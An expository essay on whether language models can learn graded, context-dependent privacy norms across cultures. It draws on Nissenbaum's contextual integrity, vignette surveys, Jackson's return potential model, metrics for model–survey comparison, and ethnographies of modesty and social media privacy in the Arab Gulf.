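# Can language models learn graded, context-dependent privacy norms across cultures?

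## Privacy as the appropriate flow of information

A privacy norm is a shared expectation about which personal information may pass to whom, and on what terms. People follow many of these norms without being able to list them. For example, when a patient tells her doctor in confidence that she has epilepsy, she shares a sensitive fact, but hardly anyone would say she has lost privacy.

Whether it is appropriate to share a fact depends on who receives it, on what terms, and who sends it. If a doctor passes a patient's epilepsy diagnosis in confidence to a neurologist who is going to treat her, nothing is wrong. If he passes it to her employer, most people would call it a betrayal. Sharing it with the neurologist also becomes wrong if the doctor sells the record or gives the neurologist permission to repeat the diagnosis socially. The sender matters too. The patient may tell the doctor about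 her epilepsy herself, but a priest who learned of it in her confession does wrong by telling him, even though the doctor learns the same fact.

The textbook *Bit by Bit* has a similar pair: many people would not mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor, and would be unhappy if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. (That pair changes the recipient and the terms together, so it can't show which of the two people object to. Probably both.)

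Language models now write emails, keep notes on their users and talk in shared rooms, so they too pass personal information from one party to another. To study whether they can learn the norms that people apply to such cases, in degrees and across cultures, it helps to have a theory of what those norms are.

### The five parameters

Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, built a theory of privacy on judgements like these and called it contextual integrity. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she wanted to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which older theories handled badly. She worked out the theory in a book, *Privacy in Context* (2009). Even a critic, Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, calls it a dominant academic theory of privacy, and perhaps the dominant one.

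In its mature form, which Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, sets out, five parameters describe any information flow:

- the sender, who passes the information on;
- the recipient, who gets it;
- the subject, whom it concerns;
- the information type, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a grade;
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes: in confidence, with consent, by sale, as the law requires, and so on.

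A description of an information flow identifies the sender, recipient and subject by their social roles, such as physician, priest or customer. The same person can be someone's doctor and neighbour, and different norms apply to her in each role.

The transmission principle is the least familiar item on the list, and Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, compares it to a sluicegate. Her example is a mortgage. You apply for a loan and sign a waiver that lets the bank obtain your credit report from the credit bureau Equifax. You are the subject, Equifax is the sender, the bank is the recipient, the fields of the credit report are the information type, and the transmission principle is "with the subject's signed waiver". Take away the waiver and the other four stay as they were, but the gate should now be shut. (The 2015 paper speaks of three parameters because it counts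 the three actors as one.)

A description of an information flow should specify all five parameters because people fill in whatever is left out, and they don't all fill it in the same way. The lecture slides *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2025) pair the rule that schools must inform parents of their children's academic progress with the rule that universities must do so too, "with children's permission?" Without the part about permission, one reader will imagine a student who has agreed and another will imagine a student who has not. They may then disagree about the rule even though they agree about every actual case.

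In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) asked 569 people to rate how well vignettes (short scenarios) met their privacy expectations, and systematically varied who received the data and how the recipient used it. Ratings of supposedly sensitive information depended heavily on both. Even respondents whom an older, widely used survey scheme would class as "unconcerned" about privacy rated the vignettes, on average, as falling short of their expectations. So it is rather unclear what a question such as "how sensitive is your medical history?" measures when it specifies neither the recipient nor the use.

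Leaving out a parameter can also hide a change in an information flow. On an ordinary street you can see who is looking at you, but with a street camera you can't. Nissenbaum argues that the camera changes the transmission principle, because the flow is no longer reciprocal. Defenders of the camera leave out this parameter when they point out, correctly, that any passer-by could see the same people.

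Nissenbaum allows shortcuts in specifying the parameters. In healthcare the subject is nearly always the patient, so it can go unstated, and the designers of a hospital's access system can work with a limited set of roles. She is also unsure that five parameters are enough. Her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth for how the recipient uses the information, and by 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded" that the theory might need it. The 2016 survey gives his proposal some support, since use was one of the two factors that affected people's ratings.

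### Secrecy, control, and the public/private line

The simplest rival view is that privacy is secrecy, or limited access, so the less others know about you, the more privacy you have. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, quotes a version from Ruth Gavison, who defines privacy as "a limitation of others' access to an individual". On this view, the patient gives up some privacy in exchange for treatment whenever she sees her doctor. Nissenbaum objects that if every useful flow of information reduces privacy, people will always be weighing privacy against health, security or convenience, and will usually give it up. On her account, the patient gives up no privacy, because the flow of information to her doctor is appropriate.

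More philosophers have probably defined privacy as control over information about oneself than as appropriate flow. *The right to privacy unveiled* lists Alan Westin and Charles Fried among them and suggests that control theories, taken broadly, may be in the majority. Nissenbaum replies that control by the subject is only one transmission principle among many. Tax authorities require people to reveal their earnings, and voters expect to know how their representatives vote, whatever the representatives would prefer. A defender of control could answer that these are justified limits on a right, not evidence that no such right exists. That answer seems fair, but the defender has more trouble with consent that people give without understanding it, which is how most consent on the internet works. Users formally exercise control by clicking, yet are still indignant when they find out where the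 data went.

The last rival view separates private information, which deserves protection, from public information, which anyone may use. Nissenbaum originally argued against this view. Other shoppers can see what is in your trolley, but it doesn't follow that a data broker may collect the contents of everyone's trolleys. Machine learning has made the distinction harder to maintain, since software can now infer sensitive facts from innocuous ones. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) dispute the conclusion that types of data therefore no longer matter, and they think many claims about what AI can infer are inflated. But they agree that the type of data can't by itself determine what deserves protection.

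This disagreement affects how to teach and test a model. If privacy were secrecy, a list of forbidden topics would be enough. If it were control, the model would need only a record of what each person had consented to. If it is appropriate flow, the model would need information about social roles, such as those of doctors, employers, priests and neurologists.

### Four tenets and two stages

Nissenbaum's 2019 article puts the theory into four tenets (she calls them theses), each of which builds on the one before:

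1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information.
2. A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the privacy norms of its context.
3. The five parameters define those norms.
4. The ethical legitimacy of a norm depends on the interests of the people it affects, on ethical and political values, and on the purposes of the context.

Someone might accept that privacy is the appropriate flow of information and still think that something other than social norms determines which flows are appropriate.

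Here, "context" means a sphere of social life, such as healthcare, education or politics, with its own roles, activities, norms and aims. Two doctors who discuss a patient in a supermarket are still in the context of healthcare, because location does not define a context. Norms are looser than rules and can be explicit or tacit, strict or approximate. They can also change over time and differ between cultures.

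Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that the 2004 article instead divided norms into two kinds. Norms of appropriateness govern what one may reveal in a context, and norms of distribution govern where that information may go next. Friends tell each other nearly everything, so friendship has loose norms of appropriateness, but its norms of distribution are tight. With five parameters the distinction is no longer needed, because when a friend repeats a story to a third person, that is another flow, with a new sender and recipient.

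An analysis has two stages, the first of which is descriptive. *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) divides this stage into three steps: identify the flow, identify the established norm, and check whether the flow departs from it. The paper also argues that most work on language models misapplies the theory. A priest who reveals a confession departs from the established norm, and Nissenbaum calls such a departure a prima facie violation. Whether a flow departs from a norm is largely a matter of fact about a society, which an investigator could settle by asking people.

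The other stage is ethical. Without it, the theory would condemn every new flow of information. The analyst compares the new flow with the established norm on the three grounds named in the fourth tenet: the interests of those affected, fairness and autonomy, and the purpose of the context. If medical records leak, for example, the patient may lose a job, while an employer would like to hire healthy people. Nissenbaum considers the third ground distinctive. If patients fear that their records will be shared, some will lie to their doctors or stay away, and then they and other people will get sicker, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. The same reasoning can also justify sharing a patient's information. A doctor who reports an infectious disease to the health authorities departs from strict confidentiality, but in extracts from the 2009 book that Internet2 reproduces, Nissenbaum finds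 this acceptable because it serves the values of healthcare.

This comparison initially favors established norms because Nissenbaum presumes that they reflect a settled compromise between many interests. She concedes that critics may call this naive and say that norms become entrenched because they suit the powerful.

Other critics doubt that the procedure yields definite answers. Diamantis cites the sociologist James Rule, who thought that conscientious analysts could apply it to the same facts and reach different conclusions. This objection seems strongest against the ethical stage, but it has some force against the descriptive stage, at least where a technology is new and somebody has to decide which older practice it resembles. For example, Diamantis reports that scholars of contextual integrity have compared search engines to public libraries. If the comparison holds, a company that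 shares your search history has broken the norm that librarians follow. Nissenbaum now says that an analyst can do without such a precedent and go straight to interests, values and purposes. That removes the problem of choosing an analogy but leaves more to the analyst's judgement.

### Language models as senders

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, so it can write answers, letters or computer code. Its input text is called the prompt. Developers can adjust a trained model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. An agent is a language model that acts for a user through tools such as email, files or a browser.

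Ordinary software sends information where its programmers or users direct it, but an agent has much more latitude. When asked to draft a status update for a manager, it may look through the user's inbox, calendar and private notes, then decide which information to pass on without the user having specified it. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, give the example of a user who wants to send a colleague the office supplies on a shopping list. The agent also sends the personal items on the list, which would have been fine in a message to the user's family. *Say Something Else* (2026) concludes that fixed filters are inadequate because a detail that is appropriate to share with a close friend may be risky to share with a manager.

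Many assistants store what users tell them and retrieve it in later conversations, where different privacy norms may apply. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) considers a user who shares medical information while seeking health advice. The norms of that exchange allow the assistant to use the information for health advice. But a system that retrieves stored facts only by how closely their meaning matches the current conversation has no record of those norms, so it may bring up the illness in a different setting.

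When a model speaks aloud in a shared home or car, one person may mention a private appointment in the morning and another may ask about the day's plans in the afternoon. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this situation, with 7,107 spoken items in English and Chinese at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the speaker orders the model to tell no one. At the middle level, the speaker says something like "Let's keep this between us", and the model has to recognise the voice of whoever asks later. At the hardest level, the speaker gives no instruction and only makes a remark, such as a worry about medical results, which the model has to infer is confidential. In Nissenbaum's terms, the transmission principle goes from explicit at the easiest level to unspoken at the hardest. The researchers also improved a speech model's performance by fine-tuning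 it on more than 4,000 hours of audio.

A theory about people in social roles may not carry over to machines. An agent may work in several contexts at once, and its role in each is unclear. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a dispute between those who would discard contextual integrity, because agents operate where no well-defined norms exist yet, and those who would keep its central idea and change how researchers apply it. The older norms seem clear enough for the cases above, since a human assistant who sent the personal shopping list to a colleague would plainly have made a mistake.

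### Four abilities

"Learning privacy norms" could mean several different things, and a model might manage some of them without the others.

A model that has learned privacy norms would have to distinguish between information flows. Its judgement should change when the recipient changes from a neurologist to an employer, even if nothing else does, but not when the change makes no difference to people, such as a change in the colour of the doctor's car.

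A language model would have to grade information flows, because people see some as more appropriate than others. In the surveys that Nissenbaum describes in her slides, respondents answer the question "Is it OK?" on a scale from −100 to +100. A model that gets every clear case right could still treat a mild awkwardness and a serious betrayal as equally bad.

A language model would have to grade the same flow of information differently in different societies. Nissenbaum's slide about universities and parents carries the note "See cultural differences?", and she admits that many of her illustrations come from contemporary life in the United States. A model that has learned the norms of one country may apply them everywhere, and a test written in that country would not show it.

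A model would also have to act on these graded norms while doing some other task, without anyone mentioning privacy. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, had language models play two people in conversation, one holding private information and the other seeking it. The models shared the information with recipients who needed it and had a right to it, but also with people who had no right to it. An agent can also fail by withholding information it should share. An agent that never shared anything would score perfectly on a test of secrecy, so each scenario in Goel and Gurevych's benchmark contains items the agent must share as well as items it must withhold.

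## What it means for a norm to come in degrees

It is much worse to tell the whole office about someone's HIV test than about her dentist's appointment. That is a difference of degree, but "degree" can mean four different things here, and a model might get some of them right and others wrong:

- Strength is how strongly the members of a group approve or disapprove of an information flow.
- Agreement is how far the members give the same answer.
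- Certainty is how sure an observer is about what the group thinks. The observer might be a researcher, a newcomer or a language model.
- Detail is how much of the information the sender may disclose. (One study of smart speakers, for example, distinguishes three levels of detail.)

Detail is a property of the information flow, while strength, agreement and certainty describe judgements about it. Researchers often report only the average rating, which makes the last three easy to confuse.

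Suppose people in two societies rate how acceptable it is to tell a neighbour what a friend earns, on a scale from −4 to +4. In the indifferent society everyone answers 0, while in the divided society half answer +4 and half answer −4. Both averages are 0, although only people in the divided society care, and they care a great deal. A researcher who has asked every inhabitant can be certain about both societies. A visitor who knows nothing about either might also guess 0 because it is the middle of the scale.

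The right behaviour is different for each of these three zeros. In the indifferent society, you can mention the salary freely. In the divided society, you would first need to find out which half your friend belongs to. The visitor would first need to learn about the society.

A language model's average rating of an information flow can look like a mild opinion when its answers are only inconsistent. If a model answers "strongly acceptable" to one wording of a question and "strongly unacceptable" to another, the average falls in the middle of the scale. In *Privacy Bias in Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu found that models' ratings varied a lot when they paraphrased the question or changed the order of the answer options. They therefore left a flow blank in their comparisons when a model's answers to it were inconsistent.

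### Permissions and prohibitions

One formal version of contextual integrity leaves out degrees. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2006) expresses privacy norms in temporal logic, a formal language that can describe the order of events. A formula can require that a patient consent before a disclosure, or that the hospital notify her afterwards. Standard algorithms can then check whether a system complies.

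Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, explain how the norms combine. A positive norm says that a flow may occur if some condition holds. A negative norm says that it may occur only if some condition holds. Write P₁, P₂ and so on for the conditions of the positive norms that apply to a flow, and N₁, N₂ and so on for those of the negative norms. The flow is permissible when

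(P₁ or P₂ or …) and (N₁ and N₂ and …)

is true. One permission is enough, but the flow must satisfy every restriction.

Their examples come from HIPAA, the American health privacy law. One positive norm lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment. A negative norm requires the patient's authorisation for any disclosure of psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions, such as the therapist's own use of the notes to treat the patient. If a hospital sends a therapist's notes to another clinic for treatment without authorisation, the flow satisfies the positive norm but breaks the negative one, so the hospital has violated the law. Datta's group formalised the entire HIPAA Privacy Rule in this way, along with an American financial privacy law.

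An observer can still be unsure whether someone broke an all-or-nothing norm. HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a death if the hospital suspects a crime, but the hospital's records may not show what anyone suspected. Datta and colleagues mark each fact in such records as true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of the policy as it can and returns the rest to be checked when more information is available or a human auditor can look at it. An unknown fact can leave the observer unsure whether the disclosure was lawful, but it doesn't make the disclosure slightly wrong.

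Permissions and prohibitions suit the law, since a court has to decide whether a hospital broke the rule, but they suit unwritten norms less well. To connect the two, Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, translated ordinary users' privacy expectations into rules in Datalog, a logic programming language. This bases the rules on what people think. But any translation from opinions into yes-or-no rules needs a cut-off, and two information flows that people rate almost identically can end up on opposite sides of it.

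### The return potential model

Social psychologists had a model of graded norms decades earlier. *A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles* (Jackson, 1963) sets out the return potential model, which takes one situation and one kind of behaviour that a person can do more or less of. The norm is the whole curve on a graph with the amount of the behaviour on the horizontal axis and the "return", meaning how much other people would approve or disapprove of each amount, on the vertical axis.

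Jackson used the model to study authority in four state mental hospitals. In one situation, a patient whose wife is visiting asks his psychiatrist whether he can go home with her for three days. Staff, from attendants to superintendents, read the situation and rated six possible responses, each more authoritative than the last, on a nine-point scale from "approve highly" to "disapprove highly". They took about an hour to get through 42 situations.

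The model works equally well for a disclosure. Suppose a woman misses a meeting because she is at a fertility clinic, and a client asks her assistant where she was. The assistant's six options below run from least to most detail. The ratings, on a scale from −4 to +4, are invented averages of what her colleagues would think of each option.

| What the assistant does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Doesn't answer | −1 |
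| Says she couldn't make it | +3 |
| Says she had a medical appointment | +1 |
| Says she was at the hospital | −1 |
| Says she was at the fertility clinic | −3 |
| Forwards the appointment letter | −4 |

The highest point of the curve, at "couldn't make it", is the ideal behaviour, which is what people often mean by "the norm". The range of tolerable behaviour consists of the options with positive ratings, here two of the six. Jackson found this range hard to use in research because it depends on how the investigator divides up the scale. Adding three more vague excuses to the table would widen the range without any change in what people think.

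Intensity measures how much people care. It is the curve's average distance from zero, which here is (1 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 4) / 6, or about 2.2. Jackson also compares approval with disapproval by subtracting the total size of the negative ratings from the sum of the positive ones. This gives 4 − 9 = −5, so the assistant risks more disapproval by saying the wrong thing than it can gain in approval by saying the right one.

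Jackson uses "crystallisation" to mean how much people agree. He measures it by adding up the variance of their ratings at each point on the curve, so a low total means high crystallisation. A norm exists most clearly where intensity and crystallisation are both high. Crystallisation alone is not enough, because people may agree that they don't care about a behaviour. Jackson expects the most agreement about behaviour that everyone regards as a personal matter.

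Jackson calculates intensity from the curve of averages, so the +4s and −4s in the divided society cancel. Its intensity is therefore 0, even though everybody in it feels as strongly as the scale allows. Only crystallisation distinguishes this society, where the variance is 16, from the indifferent one, where it is 0. A researcher who wants to know how much people care should ignore the sign of each person's rating before averaging.

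He found that in at least some of the hospitals, staff felt more strongly about authority where they disagreed about it than where they agreed. The way he calculated intensity can't explain this pattern, because disagreement about whether an act is good or bad lowers his measure. The finding is about authority in a few mental hospitals in the middle of the last century, and privacy may be different, but it suggests that the divided society can exist outside a philosopher's example.

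The model can also represent rights and duties. If you have a right to do something, others don't disapprove, but they needn't applaud either, so the curve runs slightly above zero and then drops steeply once you exceed your right. A permission in temporal logic is roughly the same curve with the steep drop replaced by an abrupt one. If you have a duty, others strongly disapprove when you fail to do it. For example, when a relative has a duty to tell a paramedic about a patient's allergies, the curve is lowest where the relative discloses nothing.

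Jackson distinguishes between "expect" meaning to predict that someone will do something and "expect" meaning to demand it, and his scale measures only the demand. The distinction matters for language models. A model that has read a lot about office life may correctly predict that colleagues will gossip about the fertility clinic, but it would be a mistake to infer that they approve of the gossip.

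### Recovering graded norms from vignettes

A return potential curve varies only the amount of a behaviour and holds the rest of the situation fixed. But contextual integrity has five parameters, and people's reaction to one may depend on the others. Factorial vignette surveys therefore vary several details at once. A computer fills in a template at random for each question, respondents rate the result, and a regression estimates how much each detail contributed to the ratings. Respondents never have to explain their reasons, which they may not know. They also find it harder to give the answer that makes them look good when so much changes between questions.

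Martin and Nissenbaum (2020), in *What Is It About Location?*, used this method to study location data collected about people in public places. In three surveys of a representative panel of Americans, each respondent rated 30 vignettes on a slider from "definitely not OK" (−100) to "definitely OK" (+100). The surveys had 480, 483 and 435 respondents after the researchers removed those who hardly moved the slider or nearly always pushed it to one end.

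In the first survey, each vignette named who acquired the data, where the data came from, and where the data showed the person to be. For example, an employer might use a mapping app to work out whether someone was at a liquor store. Six recipients, six sources and eight places make 288 possible vignettes, too many for one person to rate, so 480 people rated 30 each, for a total of 14,400 ratings. The second survey added how long the tracking lasted, from a few minutes to a year. The third also added an inference, such as whether the person at the liquor store has a drinking problem.

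The average rating was −28.66 in the first survey, −35.96 in the second and −46.16 in the third. What mattered most was who received the data:

| Recipient | First survey | With duration | With duration and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | −0.04 | −11.20 | −35.67 |
| Commercial location service | −47.14 | −46.09 | −46.80 |

The extra details made people much less comfortable with the FBI but made no real difference to their view of the company, perhaps because they had already assumed the worst about it. Whether the data came from a phone, a camera or a fitness app mattered much less than who received them. Respondents also seem to have filled in a missing detail, as Nissenbaum's theory predicts. They rated vignettes that didn't mention duration about the same as those that said "a few minutes", which suggests they assumed a short duration.

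The FBI's average of −0.04 could mean that respondents were indifferent, or that some were strongly in favor and others strongly against. Martin and Nissenbaum report the intraclass correlation, which bears on agreement in general. After the regression accounted for the details of the vignettes, differences between respondents made up about 33% of the remaining variation in ratings in the first survey and 45% in the third. So some people were consistently harsher than others, although part of this may come from how they use a slider.

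This needn't conflict with Martin and Nissenbaum's conclusion from their earlier survey that respondents with different attitudes to privacy had "a common vision" of what a violation is. Two people can rank the same information flows in the same order even if one rates every flow 30 points lower.

The wording of a vignette also affects its rating. In a pilot study, vignettes about "you" averaged −35.32 and vignettes about "a person" averaged −27.05, so people were more protective of their own data. What people want for themselves probably differs slightly from what they think the norm is. Martin and Nissenbaum wanted to measure the norm, so they wrote the main surveys in the third person and asked whether each situation was "OK", but they acknowledge that the method needs more work on this point.

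### Comparing a model with a survey

Researchers can ask a language model similar questions, as the benchmark ConfAIde does when it asks models to rate information flows, and compare the answers with people's. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, made this comparison for everyday behaviour in 90 societies. They argue that it needs degrees. Ratings of −0.5 in one society and −3.5 in another would both be labelled "unacceptable", and the difference would be lost.

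These measures are also useful for privacy norms. A survey could give the average rating of one behaviour in each of several societies, and a model could estimate each average.

- The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the model's estimate and the survey's figure, ignoring the sign.
- The level offset is the average gap with the sign kept, so it shows whether the model is too lenient or too strict overall.
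- The correlation across societies, r, shows whether the model identifies which societies are more accepting and which less. It runs from −1 to +1.
- The ratio of standard deviations divides the spread of the model's estimates across societies by the spread of the survey's averages. A ratio below 1 means that the model makes societies look too similar, which is called compression.

(Eriksson and colleagues calculate the correlation and the ratio for one scenario across societies, as here. They calculate the error and the offset for one society across scenarios. The arithmetic is the same.)

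Say the survey gives three societies averages of −2, 0 and +2. Here is how four models would do:

| Model's estimates | Correlation | Ratio | Mean absolute error | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8, 0, +0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| +2, 0, −2 | −1 | 1 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | undefined | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| −1, +1, +3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |

If three societies' actual scores are −2, 0 and +2, a model that answers −0.8, 0 and +0.8 puts them in the right order but understates the differences between them by more than half. A model that answers +2, 0 and −2 gets the size of the differences right but reverses the order, so it would be strict where people are relaxed and vice versa. As Eriksson and colleagues point out, a model can get either the size or the pattern of the differences right while getting the other wrong, so a test should report both.

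The other two rows show why mean absolute error is a poor measure of cultural knowledge. A model that answers 0 for every society captures none of the differences between them, yet its error is half that of the model that reverses those differences. The model that answers −1, +1 and +3 reproduces every difference exactly, but its error is larger than the compressed model's because each answer is one point too lenient.

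All these measures compare averages, so none of them measures how much people agree. A model could estimate the divided society's average at exactly 0, get a perfect score, and still tell a visitor that people there don't mind. To catch this, a test would have to ask the model how the ratings are distributed and compare its answer with the survey results.

### If action is yes or no

A sceptic might say that degrees of acceptability don't matter to an agent, because it either sends a message or doesn't, and so only has to decide whether the message is acceptable.

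Even for a single message, though, an agent that isn't certain needs to know how bad a mistake would be. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that people would mildly approve of a disclosure (+1) and a 30% chance that they would strongly disapprove (−4). With yes-or-no norms, the disclosure is probably fine and the agent sends it. With degrees, the expected rating is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5, and the agent should hold back unless there is some good reason to send it. (This calculation assumes that ratings behave like quantities, so that −4 is really four times as far from indifference as −1. That is a strong assumption, but even a rough sense of the proportions would be better than none.)

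The sceptic is also wrong to assume that there are only two options, since the woman's assistant had six. One was to say less by telling the client only that she couldn't make it, which would give the client an answer without revealing the clinic to anyone.

The kind of place someone is at can matter more than how precisely their location is given. In the pilot study by Martin and Nissenbaum, replacing GPS coordinates with a street address improved the average rating by only 5.69 points on the 200-point scale, and giving just the city improved it by 8.19. In a follow-up with about 300 people, naming the kind of place lowered ratings by much more. The average for data from a mapping app fell from +25 to −7, and the average for the FBI as recipient fell from +30 to +12. So an assistant that withholds the street address but says "she's at the clinic" has probably withheld the less sensitive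 detail.

The assistant can also ask first. Consent changes the transmission principle, so it can make an unacceptable disclosure acceptable. HIPAA, for example, allows psychotherapy notes to be disclosed with the patient's authorisation. Language models seem to have learned the general idea. Both models that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu compare on smart-home devices rated flows with the owner's consent as somewhat or strongly acceptable, though they disagreed about data that a company stores indefinitely or uses for advertising. But an assistant that asked about everything, even before saying "she couldn't make it", would be useless, so it has to judge when a question is worth the interruption. It should ask when the possible harm is serious and opinion is divided, or when it doesn't know what people think.

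The assistant can also change the channel. If the woman's husband needs to know when to pick her up, it can send him a private message and leave the clinic's name out of the calendar she shares with her team. He gets the same information either way, but a dozen other people could have seen it on the calendar.

A yes-or-no rule is enough for some requests. For example, an employer who asks for an employee's therapy notes without her knowledge should be refused.

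## Modesty as a set of rules about who may see and know

Modesty norms govern what people may show or say about their bodies, feelings and families, and to whom. A woman who follows them might leave her hair uncovered in front of her brother but put on a headscarf when his friend walks in. Anthropologists have described such norms for decades, and social media researchers have more recently studied how people apply them to photographs, names and friend requests. Most of the evidence below comes from Arab societies, and each study describes a specific group of people in a specific period.

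### Hasham among the Awlad Ali

The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod lived for nearly two years in the late 1970s and early 1980s with a community of Awlad Ali Bedouin in Egypt's Western Desert, which she describes in *Veiled Sentiments* (1986). Their word for modesty, hasham, covers both a feeling (shyness, embarrassment or shame) and the conduct that shows it. She explains women's modesty as voluntary deference to social superiors and treats sexual propriety as one part of that deference.

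Among the Awlad Ali, men earned honour through courage and independence. People who depended on others couldn't earn it that way, but they could earn respect through hasham, by showing deference. Abu-Lughod calls hasham the "Honor of the Weak" in one of her book's headings. The deference had to be voluntary, because people don't admire someone for giving way to force.

*Modesty Discourses* (Abu-Lughod, 2005), a later survey of research on Muslim communities from Africa to Asia, reports that modesty depends on who is present, as we would expect if it is a kind of deference. The demands fall most heavily on girls and young women, and they change with marriage and age. Older women are often more assertive, more relaxed in men's company and more active in public. In some places, whether a woman veils depends on the relative status of the man she meets. In many communities that insist on women's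 modesty, women are bold and use coarse or sexually explicit language among themselves.

Jackson's approval curve would therefore differ by audience. If a young wife made bawdy jokes in front of her father-in-law, the curve would presumably fall at the mildest remark, but among her friends it might stay above zero for all but the bawdiest.

The form of words matters too. Awlad Ali women and young men recited ghinnawas, or "little songs", which are lyric poems of about two lines. Abu-Lughod collected more than 450 of them. In a ghinnawa, people could express love or grief that would have compromised their modesty in ordinary speech, even with the same listener.

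None of the five parameters of contextual integrity is obviously the place to record this difference. Perhaps it belongs in the transmission principle, because listeners accept a poem on other terms than a plain statement. If so, anyone who turns the poem into plain prose has changed the information flow, even if the prose goes to the same listeners. (Language models turn things into plain prose all the time.)

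All of this describes one community about 45 years ago. In the afterword to the 2016 edition, Abu-Lughod describes how the Awlad Ali have increasingly been drawn into national politics and society.

### Four terms from the Gulf

Abokhodair and Vieweg (2016), in *Privacy & Social Media in the Context of the Arab Gulf*, interviewed 33 citizens of Saudi Arabia and Qatar, 22 of them women, between August 2014 and November 2015. They took contextual integrity as their benchmark for understanding privacy, and they explain the local norms with these terms:

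- Awrah literally means the intimate parts of the body. What counts as awrah depends on the situation and on how conservative people are. For women in the Gulf, it can include the hair, arms and legs, and sometimes the face.
- Hurma means sanctity. It applies to anything that it is unlawful to obtain or look at without permission, and the word can also refer to a woman, a home, a mosque or a holy month.
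- Haq al-khososyah is a person's right to keep parts of their life confidential and so protect their reputation.
- A mahram is a man whom a woman may not marry, such as her father or brother, or the man she is already married to.

In a photograph that shows a woman's hair, the hair is the awrah, hurma makes it wrong to look without permission, and haq al-khososyah entitles her to withhold the picture.

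The Quranic verse that people most often cite on women's modesty is a little like a computer system's list of permitted users. It tells women not to show their adornment except to certain people, including husbands, fathers, fathers-in-law, sons, stepsons, brothers, nephews and other women. Abu-Lughod quotes the whole list, and it does not include male cousins, whom a woman may marry.

Awrah can also cover more than the body. One Saudi man told Abokhodair and Vieweg that many men are ashamed if their friends learn their mother's name. Men often refer to a wife or mother indirectly, for example as "the mother of my children". A list of sensitive data written in Europe or America would probably include diagnoses and salaries but not a mother's first name.

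Privacy norms in the Gulf differ from those elsewhere in more than how much privacy people want. A Saudi woman who had studied in London thought Londoners respected privacy less, giving the example of a pharmacy that asked her for photo ID.

### Photographs, names and friend requests

The interviewees worked hard to control who saw what. One Saudi woman had sorted her Facebook friends into groups called "limited", "more limited" and "most limited", with six or seven levels of privacy. She had also blocked her father, because friends were tagging her in holiday pictures and pictures of her in shorts. Deference to a parent explains this better than the rule about marriageable men, which doesn't apply to her father because he is a mahram and may see her hair.

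Accepting a friend request can expose other people. Another woman had used Instagram only with women and had posted pictures of friends who normally wore a headscarf. When she began to accept men, she removed those pictures, since each new follower would have become a recipient of everything she had already posted. In an interview with Connors, in *Social media in the Arab Gulf*, Vieweg said that women's Instagram accounts tend to be private, with other women and perhaps close male relatives as followers. (Layla, a young Saudi consultant whose case opens the 2016 paper, receives requests from male colleagues and knows that accepting them would upset her family.)

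Pictures worried people much more than text did. A Saudi man closed his Facebook account for about six months after a change in the site's settings let a friend see and "like" a family photo that showed his sister without a headscarf. A woman studying abroad appeared unveiled in a promotional video for her university, and people from her hometown found it through Google and told her mother. Her sister then phoned to ask her to remove the tag with her name. Abokhodair and Vieweg note that the same video would have been a source of pride if the student had been a man.

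Location also mattered. A Saudi man who had studied in the United States said he had posted whatever he liked there, as long as it was proper and concerned only him, but would not do so at home. Abokhodair (2017), in *Transnational Saudi Arabian Youth and Facebook*, studied 34 young Saudis before, during or after their time in America and found that they learned to move between the two sets of norms. So an observer can't tell from nationality alone which norm a person is following at a given time.

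For *Surveillance & Modesty on Social Media* (2016), Vieweg and Adam Hodges interviewed 11 Qataris. Vieweg told Connors that in the Gulf everybody monitors everybody else online, which keeps social norms in place, and that scolding someone on social media is perfectly acceptable there.

These studies must share many of their interviewees, so they support each other less than separate samples would. *Photo Sharing in the Arab Gulf* (2017), which finds that a collective self often outweighs the autonomous self when people decide which photos to share, is based on 42 interviews with Saudis and Qataris. Abokhodair, Hodges and Vieweg (2017) report in *Adapting Social Media to Arabian Gulf Norms* that the whole research programme included 45 interviews. Abokhodair and Vieweg also say that the 33 people in their own paper, who were all educated and had mostly spent time abroad, were probably more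 open-minded than many of their compatriots.

In *Privacy and Twitter in Qatar*, Abokhodair, Abbar and colleagues (2016) collected over 8.5 million tweets, posted between September 2006 and July 2014, from about 12,000 accounts with common Qatari family names. No single Arabic word means "privacy", so they searched for 26 related terms and found 18,233 tweets. Arabic speakers on the team read the 2,587 most promising and judged that only 354 concerned privacy, so the conclusions depend on about 2% of the matches.

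Without vowel marks, the Arabic words for "honour" and "display" look the same, so the search for honour also brought in tweets about display photos, which was a useful mistake. Display photos became the most discussed subject in that part of the data. One user wrote that your display photo is "the ambassador of your morals".

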